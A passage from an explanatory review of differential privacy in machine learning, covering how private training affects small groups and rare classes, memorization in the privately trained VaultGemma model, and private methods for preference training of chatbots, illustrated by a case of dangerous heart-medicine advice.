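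The theory leaves out much of what matters for a chatbot. It assumes a very wide network with a fixed second layer, shared features that do not overlap between classes, and batches that contain a fixed share of the dataset. It does not cover language or fine-tuning, the further training of a model that already has general knowledge. Its long tail also consists of atypical inputs, which are not always the ones with few relevant training records. The company's three reports, for example, could describe a typical question about a medicine that few people take.

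### Causes other than group size

Private training can affect small groups of similar size very differently. Sanyal and colleagues divided CelebA, a dataset of celebrity face photographs, into subpopulations twice, using a different set of 11 attributes each time. The two divisions had a similar range of subpopulation sizes, but private training hurt the small subpopulations much more than the rest in only one of them.

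Tran and colleagues offer an explanation. They compare the loss of a private model on each group with that of an ordinary model, and split the extra loss from one training step of DP-SGD into a part due to clipping and a part due to noise. The part due to noise is approximately

(η²/2) · Tr(Hₐ) · C²σ²,

where η is the learning rate and Tr(Hₐ) measures how sharply the loss of group a curves as the parameters move. The same random movement does more damage where the loss curves more sharply.

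For a simple classifier, this curvature grows with the square of the input's length and with the model's uncertainty. An uncertain case lies near the decision boundary between two answers, so a small change in the parameters can flip the answer. Tran and colleagues measure uncertainty as 1 minus the sum of the squared class probabilities. With two classes, a 50–50 prediction scores 0.5 and a 99–1 prediction about 0.02, so for inputs of equal length the noise raises the loss on the first about 25 times as much. A question about a cold remedy from someone who takes a heart medicine may be such a case, because it closely resembles thousands of questions for which the usual recommendation is correct.

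How much clipping weakens learning from a group depends mainly on the length of the group's gradients. Tran and colleagues prove that clipping harms one of two groups more if its average gradient is sufficiently longer than the other's. To meet this condition, a group that makes up 10 percent of the data needs an average gradient more than 24 times as long as the other group's, and a group that makes up 0.1 percent needs one about 2,500 times as long. The proof also requires a convex loss, which neural networks do not have. For very small groups, the case against clipping therefore rests on experiments and on the simpler argument that clipping shortens long gradients.

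Tran and colleagues varied the relative sizes of two groups in three tabular datasets and found little effect on the extra loss. This seems to contradict the calculation with k, but the groups were broad, such as bank customers above and below the age of 60, and probably had enough examples to outweigh the noise. Once a group has hundreds of similar examples, gradient length and distance from the boundary can matter more than another hundred, whereas having only three examples severely limits learning.

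The decision boundary also has this effect outside DP-SGD. In PATE, several models vote on labels, noise hides the exact vote, and a new model learns from the results. *On the Fairness Impacts of Private Ensembles Models* (2023) reports that input length and closeness to the boundary also drive unequal losses in this method. When the vote is close, a little noise can change the winning label.

The harm is also limited when cases lie far from the decision boundary. *Differential Privacy has Bounded Impact on Fairness in Classification* (2022) proves that the difference in fairness between a private model and an ordinary one is at most proportional to the distance between the two models. If the models are close enough and every case is far enough from the boundary, all the predictions stay the same and the difference is zero. Private training can therefore leave a rare group unharmed if the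 model is already confident and correct about its members. This doesn't help three users who have just reported dangerous advice, because the model has to change its answer for them.

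## How much accuracy do small subgroups and rare classes lose?

In experiments with private training, small groups have lost anything from almost no accuracy to all of it. At ε = 8, one image classifier failed to identify any images from a class with about 500 training examples. At the same ε, a chest X-ray classifier was about as accurate for small groups of patients as a model trained without privacy. Researchers disagree about how much of the loss comes from privacy rather than badly chosen training settings.

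The experiments compare accuracy between groups of people or classes of object, and none of them measures harmful behaviour. They count all errors equally, even though a chatbot's errors about a rare heart medicine could be harmless or fatal. The results therefore show how well a private model learns about a small group, but an overseer also wants to know how harmful the model's errors are.

### Faces, tweets, species and Reddit posts

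Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, trained networks with and without DP-SGD and compared how much accuracy large and small groups lost. They kept ε below 10 for most tasks. One task was to classify faces as male or female after training on 29,500 lighter-skinned faces and 500 darker-skinned ones. DP-SGD lowered accuracy more on the darker-skinned faces. The test set had 5,000 faces in the same proportions, so only about 83 were darker-skinned, and chance alone could shift the accuracy on that group by several percentage points.

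One test divided 60,000 faces into 72 subgroups by age, gender and skin colour. The private model tended to be less accurate on the smaller subgroups, and it lost the most accuracy on those where the ordinary model was already weak.

The training data for classifying tweets as positive or negative contained 60,000 tweets in standard American English and 1,000 in African-American English. The private model could not match the ordinary one after two days of training, so the researchers made the task easier by adding an emoji to 90 percent of the tweets that indicated both the correct answer and the dialect. At ε = 3.87 and ε = 8.99, the private models then learned the standard tweets almost perfectly, but lost much more accuracy than the ordinary model on the African-American English ones. They failed to make full use of a nearly perfect clue, even though each emoji for the smaller group appeared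 in about 450 tweets.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also sorted 60,000 nature photographs into eight classes, ranging in size from birds (20,574 images) to ray-finned fishes (1,119). At ε = 4.67, the private model almost matched the ordinary one on the large classes but did much worse on the small ones. Both models did well on reptiles, a fairly small class, so size was not the only factor. Because private training took about four days, the researchers completed it with only one set of training settings, including a batch size of just 32.

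In their last task, the researchers used federated learning with 80,000 users to train a language model to predict the next word in Reddit posts. The private and ordinary models both reached an overall accuracy of about 18 percent, but the private one was less accurate for users with vocabularies of 500 to 1,000 words. It was about as accurate for users with large vocabularies, and much more accurate for those with tiny ones, who wrote mostly in emojis and symbols. The researchers had replaced these with a single placeholder that was easy to predict. The private model favoured the most common words even though its privacy guarantee was extremely weak, because the noise in each direction was only about a hundredth of the cap on one user's update.

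### Clipping and noise, separately and together

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov separated the effects of clipping and noise using MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They cut the number of 8s from 5,851 to 500 and left about 6,000 of each other digit. Ordinary training reached 97 percent accuracy on the 8s and 99 percent on the 2s. Clipping alone and noise alone each lowered accuracy on the 8s to 93 percent. Using both, at ε = 6.23, lowered it to 77 percent, while accuracy on the 2s fell only to 98 percent.

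Clipping alone and noise alone each lowered accuracy on the 8s by 4 percentage points, but together they lowered it by 20. With noise alone, the average gradient of the 8s had a length of more than 20, enough to outweigh the noise. With clipping alone, their gradients were shorter, but there was no noise to outweigh. With both, their average gradient before clipping reached a length of 170 and was still 110 after 60 passes through the data. The network was still making large errors on 8s, but DP-SGD cut each example's gradient to length 1 and added noise of similar size.

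Longer training did not close the gap. Larger batches narrowed it, but they also raised ε. When the researchers left only 50 examples of the digit 8 in the data, the private network could not learn the digit at any ε below 10.

According to the earlier formula for k similar examples, 500 examples should have been more than enough. With these training settings, if they all pushed in the same direction, they would outweigh the noise in that direction by a factor of about 300. The formula's simplifying assumptions evidently make it far too optimistic for a group as varied as real 8s.

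### Hospital patients

In *Chasing Your Long Tails*, Suriyakumar, Papernot and colleagues (2020) found much larger losses in medical data, using records of 21,877 intensive-care stays and 112,120 chest X-rays. Their main measure was AUROC, the chance that a model scores a random patient with a condition higher than a random patient without it. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| Task and type of model | AUROC without privacy | AUROC with DP-SGD | ε |
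|---|---|---|---|
| Death in intensive care, logistic regression | 0.82 | 0.60 | 3.5 |
| Death in intensive care, neural network | 0.79 | 0.53 | 2.7 |
| Stay of more than three days, logistic regression | 0.69 | 0.60 | 3.5 |
| Start of a drug to raise blood pressure, logistic regression | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.9 |
| 14 conditions in chest X-rays, neural network | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.8 |

At the same ε, logistic regression lost more than twice as much accuracy in predicting deaths, which are rare, as in predicting long stays, which are common. The X-ray result is weaker evidence that privacy reduces accuracy, because the same network scored only 0.51 even at an ε of about 174,000, which gives no practical protection. Unsuitable training settings probably caused most of that failure.

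Suriyakumar and colleagues also compared Black with white patients in intensive care, and women with men in the X-ray data. Private training made little difference on four standard measures of fairness. They think this is because the private models did so badly for everyone.

Suriyakumar and colleagues then examined which patients' records shaped the predictions. They used an influence function, which estimates how much a training record raises or lowers the error on a test case without retraining the model. They applied it to the logistic regression that predicts death, because the method assumes a simple loss function that neural networks don't have. For each test patient, they added up the influence of each group of training patients, counting records that lowered the error as positive.

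In ordinary training, the records of patients who had died helped most, with an average influence of 2.28. In private training at ε = 3.5, their average influence fell to 0.04, and survivors' records helped most. For Black test patients, the average influence of Black training patients fell from 0.44 to 0.12, and white patients became the most helpful group.

The finding about ethnicity is uncertain. The influence of Black training patients varied widely between Black test patients, with a standard deviation of 2.19 before private training and 1.45 after it. White patients' records also had a slightly harmful average influence on Black test patients at ε = 3.5, so their rank as "most helpful" seems to come from a few extreme values.

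The drop is larger for patients who had died, and it appeared even in a model that still worked fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.76. At that model's ε of about 350,000, these patients' average influence had already fallen to 0.03. An ε that large provides no meaningful privacy guarantee, so clipping and the small amount of noise must have caused the drop, not the guarantee itself. An overseer who checked only the model's accuracy would miss how little it had learned from the deaths in its data.

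### Noisy votes and synthetic data

Losses also depend on the private training method. In PATE, models called "teachers" each train on a separate part of the sensitive data, then vote on labels for public data.

Uniyal, Naidu and colleagues (2021), in *DP-SGD vs PATE*, compared the two methods on MNIST with 500 images of the digit 8 and 5,000 of each other digit. At ε values of 0.5, 5 and 15, PATE was at least about twice as accurate as DP-SGD on the 8s. They attribute this to DP-SGD adding noise to every update, whereas PATE's teachers train without noise. On photographs of house numbers, however, both methods scored below 5 percent on the 8s, which had 2,500 images against 5,000 for most other digits. A class half the size of the others should not be that hard to learn, so the low scores may be due more to the training than to privacy.

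PATE's advantage depends on the number of teachers, and ten worked best in this experiment. With 250 teachers, each was trained on only two 8s on average, and accuracy on 8s fell to nearly zero. If the company in the heart-medicine case divided its data among 50 teachers, at most three would be trained on the three reports, and the others could outvote them. PATE also requires unlabelled public data, a requirement Suriyakumar and colleagues considered unrealistic in health care.

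Some organisations train a model with DP to imitate real records, then release the synthetic records it generates. Ganev, Oprisanu and De Cristofaro (2022), in *Robin Hood and Matthew Effects*, tested three such generators on census, hospital, shopping and digit data, and found that the generators changed group sizes in opposite ways.

PrivBayes, which adds noise to counts of records with particular attributes, made small groups larger relative to big ones, probably because it replaces negative counts with zero. Suppose a group has no members and the noise has an average size of 10. Half of the noisy counts are negative and become zero, so the average count is 5 instead of 0. Large counts hardly ever fall below zero, so their average barely changes.

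PATE-GAN, a generator based on PATE, usually made small groups smaller. In hospital data from Texas, it produced hardly any members of the minority sex when they made up less than 25 percent of the real records, except at the strictest privacy setting, ε = 0.01. When Ganev and colleagues cut the number of 8s in MNIST to a tenth, PATE-GAN produced no 8s, even without privacy noise. Splitting the data among teachers may have been enough to lose them. A third generator, based on DP-SGD, kept group sizes roughly right in some tests and distorted them in others.

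Classifiers trained on the synthetic data generally lost more accuracy on minorities, or gave more variable results for them, whether the generator had enlarged or shrunk the group. An auditor who only counted the records PrivBayes generated could therefore think a minority was well represented even if its records had lost much of their useful information.

Ganev and colleagues also trained private logistic regressions on the real census data, varying the proportion of women and testing values of ε in steps of ten. Smaller groups began to lose more accuracy than the majority at weaker privacy guarantees (higher ε).

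| Women's share of the records | Largest tested ε at which women lost more accuracy than men |
|---|---|
| 50 percent | 0.1 |
| 25 percent | 1 |
| 10 percent | 1 |
| 5 percent | 10 |
| 1 percent | 100 |

### Private models without a wider gap

Berrada, De and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*, trained private models that read chest X-rays almost as well as non-private models. They first trained a network with 72 million parameters on 14 million public images, without privacy, then fine-tuned it with DP-SGD on two collections of X-rays, one of 224,000 and one of 377,000. They used batches of 4,096 images, carefully chose the amount of noise, and averaged the parameters over many steps. They chose a network without batch normalisation, a common component that does not work with DP-SGD because it mixes information between examples.

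On the smaller collection, the private model's AUROC was 0.89 at ε = 8 and 0.86 at ε = 1, compared with 0.90 for the same network trained without privacy. On the larger collection, it was 0.80 at ε = 8, compared with 0.81 without privacy. Suriyakumar and colleagues' X-ray network was also pretrained on public images but did no better than guessing. Pretraining alone therefore cannot explain why the results differ, although the studies used different X-ray collections.

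Berrada and colleagues compared patient groups defined by age, sex, race, insurance type and some combinations of these, over 20 training runs. The gap between a group's AUROC and that of all patients was about the same in private and ordinary models. On average this held at every group size, but results for small groups varied more, so a particular small group could still do worse under private training. They caution that a group may need some minimum size to avoid a wider gap. Their privacy guarantee covers only the X-rays, not the public images, and its privacy unit is one X-ray, not one patient.

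The same paper reports one of the most severe losses in this literature. Berrada and colleagues trained networks from scratch on CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs in ten classes, and reduced the number of cats to a tenth, or about 500. At ε = 8, the private network never labelled any image as a cat, although its overall accuracy was about 75 percent. Cars are easier to recognise, and with a quarter or half of the usual number, the private network did as well on them as an ordinary network of the same overall accuracy. With a tenth, it did much worse. The number of examples needed depends on the class, since about 500 were far too few for cats but gave Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov 77 percent accuracy on handwritten 8s.

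When all the classes were the same size, the private network reached 81 percent accuracy overall and the ordinary one 93 percent, and the private network's accuracy varied more between classes. When Berrada and colleagues stopped the ordinary training early, at about 80 percent accuracy, that network's weakest class did about as badly as the private network's. They conclude that the private network's lower overall accuracy caused the extra variation, and that better private training would reduce it. This is good evidence about the cause, but a developer choosing between finished models would compare the private one with the 93 percent model, and in that comparison the weakest class does lose more accuracy.

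Berrada and colleagues also trained 50 networks at each ε and found that accuracy on a single class varied greatly from run to run. It was often unclear which class had the lowest accuracy, so comparisons based on a few runs can mislead. The order of difficulty also changed with ε. Apart from cats and birds, deer were the hardest class when ε was below about 4, and dogs were the hardest above it. A test at one ε may therefore miss the group most at risk at another.

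### Privacy or poor tuning?

Researchers often reuse the settings that worked best in ordinary training, such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data, when they train with DP-SGD. Santana de Oliveira, Kaplan and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of Fairness Notions under Differential Privacy*, argue that this practice has made private models look less fair than they need to be. They tuned private and ordinary networks separately on five datasets about income, employment, law students and re-arrest. In the private models tuned this way, differences between groups mostly shrank or stayed negligible compared with ordinary training.

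*Private and Fair Machine Learning* (Demelius, Kowald and colleagues, 2025) tested this claim on six datasets at ε = 5. Tuning always improved overall accuracy but only sometimes narrowed the gap between groups. The table shows the difference in accuracy between two groups, in percentage points, for five of the datasets.

| Task and smaller group (share of the data) | Ordinary training | DP-SGD with reused settings | DP-SGD with its own settings |
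|---|---|---|---|
| Re-arrest, women (18 percent) | 4.9 | 11.5 | 2.7 |
| Income, women (32 percent) | 11.3 | 12.0 | 11.8 |
| Employment, people with impaired vision (2 percent) | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Sex of a face, people with glasses (7 percent) | 5.4 | 9.1 | 9.3 |
| Handwritten digits, 8s compared with 2s (0.9 percent) | 8.8 | 33.4 | 36.3 |

In the re-arrest data, the reused settings had lowered the private model's overall accuracy to 55 percent, compared with 65 percent for the ordinary model. Tuning fixed both the low accuracy and the gap. For faces and digits, tuning raised overall accuracy but left the gap as wide as before. A group's small size alone does not explain the remaining gap, because people with impaired vision made up only 2 percent of the employment data and their accuracy gap did not grow. Their AUROC gap did grow, from 3.5 to 4.3 points, even after tuning, so whether a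 study finds unequal harm can depend on the measure it uses.

This study does not refute Berrada and colleagues, because it did not test their approach. Demelius and colleagues used small networks without pretraining and batches of at most 512. They also tried many settings on the private data, which leaks some information about it, and did not include this leakage in their ε.

Changes to clipping have helped in some cases. Demelius and colleagues tested a version of DP-SGD that scales all gradients down together, which better preserves their relative lengths. With tuned settings, it reduced the gap for handwritten 8s from 36.3 to 25.6 points, but it did not consistently improve results across the datasets. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (2025) adds a minimum cap to methods that adjust the cap during training, so that clipping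 suppresses the gradients of minorities less. It reports significantly better accuracy on the worst-performing class.

Research from 2026 has not settled the dispute. In experiments that year, Zhang and colleagues found a clear loss of accuracy on atypical images at ε = 8. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) gives a theory in which unequal features, clipping and unequal amounts of data all contribute to the gap. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which DP-SGD widened accuracy gaps for underrepresented groups.

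There is the least evidence for the situation closest to the heart-medicine case, where a developer fine-tunes a capable pretrained model with well-tuned settings for private training but has only a handful of relevant records. Berrada and colleagues reduced the size of a class only in networks that they trained from scratch. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov started from pretrained networks for faces and species, but their smallest species class had more than a thousand images, and they had little computing time for tuning.

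## What do privately trained language models learn, and what do they miss?

VaultGemma, which Google released in September 2025, was then the largest open-weight language model trained from scratch with DP. It was trained on the same 13 trillion tokens of web text, code and scientific articles as Gemma 2, which Google trained without DP. Its test results show which kinds of knowledge a model can learn from such data under DP.

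### General skills survive better than facts

*VaultGemma* compares the model with Gemma 3 1B, a newer Google model of about the same size, and with the largest version of GPT-2, from 2019. Neither was trained privately. The table shows each model's percentage of correct answers on four standard tests.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science exam questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
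| Choosing the most plausible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Everyday social situations (SIQA) | 46.2 | 49.3 | Not given |
| Factual trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

The first three tests are multiple-choice, so a model that guesses scores 25, 25 and 33 percent. VaultGemma's lead over guessing is about 58, 39 and 80 percent of Gemma 3's. In trivia, where a model has to produce the answer, its score is only 28 percent of Gemma 3's. VaultGemma's largest loss is therefore in specific facts. Privacy doesn't explain the whole gap, because VaultGemma uses the older architecture and training recipe of Gemma 2. The trivia score also doesn't separate facts found on thousands of pages from facts found on only a few.

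Google says that VaultGemma can generally supply a fact that appears in many training sequences, but it doesn't say how many are enough. The training settings and the earlier formula for k similar examples give a rough estimate. The data contain about 12.7 billion sequences, and each one was used in about four batches during training. About 48 sequences whose gradients point in the same direction would produce a signal equal to the noise in that direction, and about 140 would produce one three times as large as the noise. The true numbers are probably higher, because real gradients only partly agree and a brief warning may share its sequence, and therefore its capped gradient, with unrelated text.

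A model trained this way would probably learn that the cold remedy is popular, since thousands of pages recommend it. But if only a dozen pages warn people who take the heart medicine against it, their combined effect on training would be about a quarter the size of the noise.

### Why private models are small

Before training VaultGemma, Google's researchers worked out scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a model's final error from the resources spent on training it. For private models, the error depends mainly on the size of the model, the number of training steps and the ratio of noise to batch size. For each combination of model size and noise ratio, the researchers tried seven learning rates and fitted a parabola to the results to estimate the best one. They also trained each model for five different numbers of steps and fitted the curve

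L = E + A / T^α,

where L is the average prediction error, T is the number of steps, and E, A and α are fitted numbers. VaultGemma's final error was within 1 percent of the prediction.

Batch size matters so much because DP-SGD adds noise to every parameter. The average of the clipped gradients can't be longer than the clipping cap, but the length of the noise vector grows with the number of parameters. VaultGemma's σ of 0.61, divided by a batch of about 518,000 sequences, gives noise of about 1.2 millionths of the cap per parameter. Over a billion parameters, the noise vector is about 0.04 times as long as the cap. With the same σ and a batch of 5,000, it would be about 3.9 times as long as the cap.

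More parameters also mean more noise, and a larger model uses computing power that could be used for larger batches. This fits the main practical finding in *VaultGemma*, that developers should train a much smaller model with much larger batches than they would without privacy. Google also found that raising ε brings diminishing returns unless the computing power or the amount of data also grows. The scaling laws predict average error over all text, so a developer can't use them to predict which rare facts a model will miss.

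Private pretraining seems to have stayed near this size. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes private pretraining research as focused mainly on models of around one billion parameters. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, a June 2026 talk by Sinha, McKenna and colleagues, still presented VaultGemma as the proof that DP works at production scale. The rest of the talk covered private fine-tuning, which companies can apply to much larger models.

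### Repeated text survives

Google also tested whether VaultGemma reproduces its training data. The team took about a million random passages from the data, gave the model 50 tokens from each and compared its output with the next 50. VaultGemma never reproduced a passage, even when the team allowed small differences. All the ordinary Gemma models in the comparison reproduced some.

Diwan, Wang and Alabi argue in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* that this test was too easy to pass. Most random passages probably occur only once in the data, and even ordinary language models almost never reproduce such text. They instead tested VaultGemma on 14,460 passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, a large public collection of text. They kept only passages whose first half is always followed by the same text in the Pile, and excluded those whose second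 half merely repeats itself or the first half.

| Model | Exact reproduction, one attempt | Exact reproduction, best of five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 7.6 percent | 9.8 percent |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.7 percent | Not given |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.9 percent | 13.6 percent |
| Gemma 7B | 13.6 percent | Not given |

VaultGemma's rate was about 30 percent lower than Gemma 2 2B's, but part of this difference may come from size, since larger models tend to memorize more. In one case, VaultGemma was given the first half of a SHA-1 hash, a string of 40 random-looking characters, and completed it correctly. The chance of guessing the remaining 20 characters is less than one in 10²³, so the model must have learned the string from its data. This is consistent with the guarantee, which sets no limit on the combined effect of 13 or more copies.

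Repetition is the most likely reason VaultGemma reproduced none of Google's random passages but 7.6 percent of these. The evidence is indirect, because Diwan and colleagues counted repetitions in the Pile, and VaultGemma's own training data may contain more or fewer copies. They also had no comparison set of similar passages that occur only once, and a model could complete some passages because they are predictable. Each passage occurs at least five times in the Pile, but many may occur hundreds of times, which would explain why VaultGemma learned them when 50 or 60 repetitions were not enough in the smaller experiments by Noor, Ramesh and their colleagues.

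If repetition decides what survives, then private training favours whatever people copy most, whether or not it is true.

### Private fine-tuning

Developers turn a pretrained model into a chatbot by fine-tuning it on examples of good answers and on people's judgements of its answers. Most research on private chatbots applies DP only at this stage. *VaultGemma* warns that this can create a false sense of security, because the model may already have memorized personal details during pretraining without DP. But pretraining also gives the model general knowledge, so it may need to learn less from the private data.

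DP can still remove most of the benefit of fine-tuning, as *TRAP* (Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports for models fine-tuned on student essays and clinical cases. The paper's alternative splits the data randomly in half, then trains the main model on one half and a second model on the other. Wherever the main model predicts a token much better than the second, a penalty weakens or reverses the main model's learning. This brought memorization close to the level of an untrained model with little loss of usefulness, but it doesn't provide a DP guarantee.

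Such a penalty could also suppress what a model learns from rare examples. If a company split its data this way, all three reports about the cold remedy would land in the same half one time in four. The main model would then either never see them, or the penalty could suppress what it learned from them as if it were memorization.

### How models learn from human preferences

In preference training, people compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. In the heart-medicine case, a record could consist of the user's question, an answer that recommends the remedy, an answer that warns against it, and a label that marks the warning as better. Developers usually assume that the chance of preferring answer 1 to answer 2 is

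P(answer 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))),

where r₁ and r₂ are scores for the quality of the answers.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to estimate these scores. They then adjust the chatbot to give answers with high scores while staying close to its original behaviour. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, compared with the original model.

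Both methods can expose private information. A label may reveal an annotator's political views, and a prompt may reveal a user's illness. Some private versions of preference training protect only the label, while others protect the whole record.

### Protecting only the label

Jiang and colleagues protect only the label, on the assumption that the prompt and both answers are public. Their method, PrivDPO, uses the fact that the DPO gradient for one record has the form

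gradient = −β · ψ · v.

Here β is a fixed setting, and v is the direction to move the parameters to favour the preferred answer. The number ψ lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks as the model learns the preference. Reversing the label changes only ψ, which becomes ψ − 1. PrivDPO therefore needs to add noise only to ψ, whereas DP-SGD adds noise to every parameter.

At ε = 1, PrivDPO replaces ψ with ψ + 0.58 in 73 percent of cases and with ψ − 1.58 in the other 27 percent. The average result equals ψ, so the errors tend to cancel out over many records, but they may not over a few. At the start of training ψ is 0.5, so the replacement is about 1.08 or −1.08. A single record then pushes the model about twice as hard as in ordinary training, but with a 27 percent chance of pushing it the wrong way. If three records teach the same preference and would normally push in the same direction, their combined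 push goes the wrong way about 18 percent of the time. With eleven records, this falls to about 5 percent. At ε = 0.5, three records together push the wrong way 32 percent of the time.

Private training reduces average performance modestly. Jiang and colleagues trained models on Anthropic-HH, a public collection of about 161,000 comparisons of chatbot answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. They measured reward accuracy, which is how often training raised the probability of the preferred answer more than that of the rejected one. Chance would give 50 percent. Llama 3.2 3B scored 66.2 percent without privacy, 64.9 percent at ε = 1 and 61.1 percent at ε = 0.5. The method also worked on a model with 32 billion parameters, far larger than VaultGemma.

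PrivDPO suits a company whose staff write the prompts and answers and whose annotators want their choices kept private. It doesn't suit the three users' reports, because the questions in them reveal which medicine each user takes. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that protecting the label isn't enough when the text is sensitive.

The fine-tuning that precedes PrivDPO may create a separate safety problem. Before DPO, developers usually fine-tune the model on the preferred answers, but this would reveal the labels. Jiang and colleagues instead fine-tune it equally on the preferred and the rejected answers. For the heart-medicine record, this means training the model on the dangerous advice as much as on the warning. The DPO stage then has to undo the harm, using labels that sometimes favour the dangerous answer. It probably can with thousands of similar records, but three may be too few.

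### Protecting the whole record

When Jiang and colleagues trained a model with DP-SGD applied to whole records, the model learned almost nothing. Its reward accuracy was 55 percent at ε = 16, compared with 64 percent without privacy. Changing the clipping cap did not clearly improve the result.

In *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment*, Gao and Yang (2026) got much better results with DP-SGD on the same dataset. GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the one people had chosen 38.7 percent of the time without privacy and 37.0 percent at ε = 2. The two papers used different models and measures, but tuning may also explain part of the difference. Gao and Yang searched for a good learning rate and chose one twenty times as high as the one Jiang and colleagues used.

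Gao and Yang's own method, DPPrefSyn, also protects the whole record, by replacing the private records with synthetic ones.

1. Convert each answer, together with its prompt, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract the list for the rejected answer from the list for the preferred one.
2. Use private methods to compress each difference to 20 numbers and to sort the records into five clusters with similar preferences.
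3. Train a simple reward model on each cluster with DP-SGD.
4. Take prompts from a public dataset and have an ordinary language model write five answers to each.
5. For each prompt, pick a cluster at random in proportion to its size, and use its reward model to choose the best and worst answers.

Developers can then train any model on the synthetic pairs without further loss of privacy. The table compares the results on Anthropic-HH.

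| Method | Protected data | Measure | ε | With privacy | Without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrivDPO | Label | Reward accuracy | 1 | 64.9 | 66.2 |
| DP-SGD, Jiang and colleagues | Whole record | Reward accuracy | 16 | 55 | 64 |
| DP-SGD, Gao and Yang | Whole record | Win rate | 2 | 37.0 | 38.7 |
| DPPrefSyn | Whole record | Win rate | 2 | 56.5 | 57.5 |

DPPrefSyn beats even ordinary training on the real records, largely because a stronger model writes the answers. On another dataset, Gao and Yang tested DP-SGD with answers from that stronger model, which closed more than half, but not all, of the gap between DP-SGD and DPPrefSyn.

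All these results are averages over test prompts, so a method could score well even if its models learned nothing from rare examples. DPPrefSyn's design makes this likely. Its prompts come from a public dataset, and if none of them mentions the heart medicine, the synthetic data won't either. The private records influence the result mainly through five reward models with 20 numbers each. These could pass on a general preference for cautious medical answers, but are unlikely to pass on a warning about one combination of drugs.

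Clustering can also prevent the reward models from learning minority preferences. The privacy guarantee for these models depends on the smallest cluster, since each record has the most influence there. Gao and Yang therefore discard every cluster that contains less than a ninth of the records, or about 17,900 comparisons in Anthropic-HH. A smaller group with distinctive preferences either has its cluster discarded or shares one with a majority whose preferences can outweigh its own.

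Gao and Yang tested whether clusters can match real differences in preference. They had GPT-4 simulate one group that preferred answers a schoolchild could understand and another that preferred answers only a specialist could follow. In one of the resulting clusters, 93 percent of members came from a single group, and in the other, 96 percent did. But they ran this test without privacy noise, and it doesn't show what happens to a small minority.

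### Noise only in the reward model

Cho and Sun (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, also protect the whole record, but they train only the reward model with DP and leave the chatbot's parameters unchanged. The chatbot then writes several answers to each question, and the private reward model picks the one it scores highest. Because this selection is post-processing, it does not weaken the privacy guarantee.

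Their reason for this design concerns clipping. When a chatbot learns an answer that it currently considers very improbable, the gradient can be extremely long, because it contains the answer's probability in the denominator:

∇ log π(a | x) = ∇π(a | x) / π(a | x),

where π(a | x) is the probability of answer a to prompt x. Clipping shortens such gradients most, which distorts training. A simple reward model that scores fixed features of an answer has gradients of limited length, so developers can set the cap high enough that clipping rarely changes anything.

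In simulations with 1,000 records at ε = 1, Cho and Sun compared how far their method and private DPO (DPO with DP-SGD) fell short of the best possible behaviour. They divided each shortfall by that of the untrained model, so a score above 1 means that training made the model worse. When they required the model to stay close to its original behaviour, their method scored 0.43 and private DPO scored 4.80. This advantage disappeared when they allowed larger changes, and with only 100 records their method could do worse than private DPO.

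Their theory shows how a small average cost can hide a failure in rare cases. The upper bound on the shortfall is proportional, apart from logarithmic factors, to

d/n + d/(n²ε²),

where n is the number of records and d is the number of features that the reward model uses. The first term applies even without privacy. The second is smaller by a factor of nε², so at ε = 1 and with 100,000 records, privacy adds almost nothing to the average.

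But the bound requires enough variation in every feature. Suppose one feature matters only in a rare kind of prompt, such as questions from people who take the heart medicine. The theorem then applies only if the data contain at least about 8 · ln(d/ρ) such records, where d is the number of features and ρ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. With seven features, as in the simulations, and ρ = 5 percent, that is about 40 records. A company with three reports gets no guarantee from the theorem, unless the reward model can learn the same thing from records about other drugs.

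Cho and Sun use a similar case to prove that privacy must worsen results by at least a certain amount. They construct two situations that differ only in which answer is best for one rare kind of prompt. A private method can't respond strongly to the few records that distinguish the two situations, so it can't reliably choose the right answer.

Even a perfect reward model can only choose among the answers the original chatbot writes. If the chatbot warns about the heart medicine 1 percent of the time, ten answers have only about a 10 percent chance of including a warning. For the same reason, a bad reward model can't introduce dangerous advice that the chatbot would never have given.

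### Refusals and clipping

The link between improbable answers and long gradients may also affect how private training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, found that safety-trained models often rely on a few stock phrases. Half of Llama 3 8B's answers to harmful requests began with the same few words. The researchers measured the gradients for four types of safe answer to the same four harmful prompts, using the version of this model without safety training.

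| Answer that the model had to learn | Average prediction error | Gradient length |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusal | 6.74 | 58.56 |
| Unrelated fixed sentence | 7.09 | 54.37 |
| Fixed refusal with an explanation | 4.30 | 26.22 |
| Natural reply written for the prompt | 1.23 | 7.34 |

The model assigned the stock refusal a probability almost as low as that of an unrelated sentence. A natural reply, which explains why the particular request is harmful, was much closer to what the model already tended to write.

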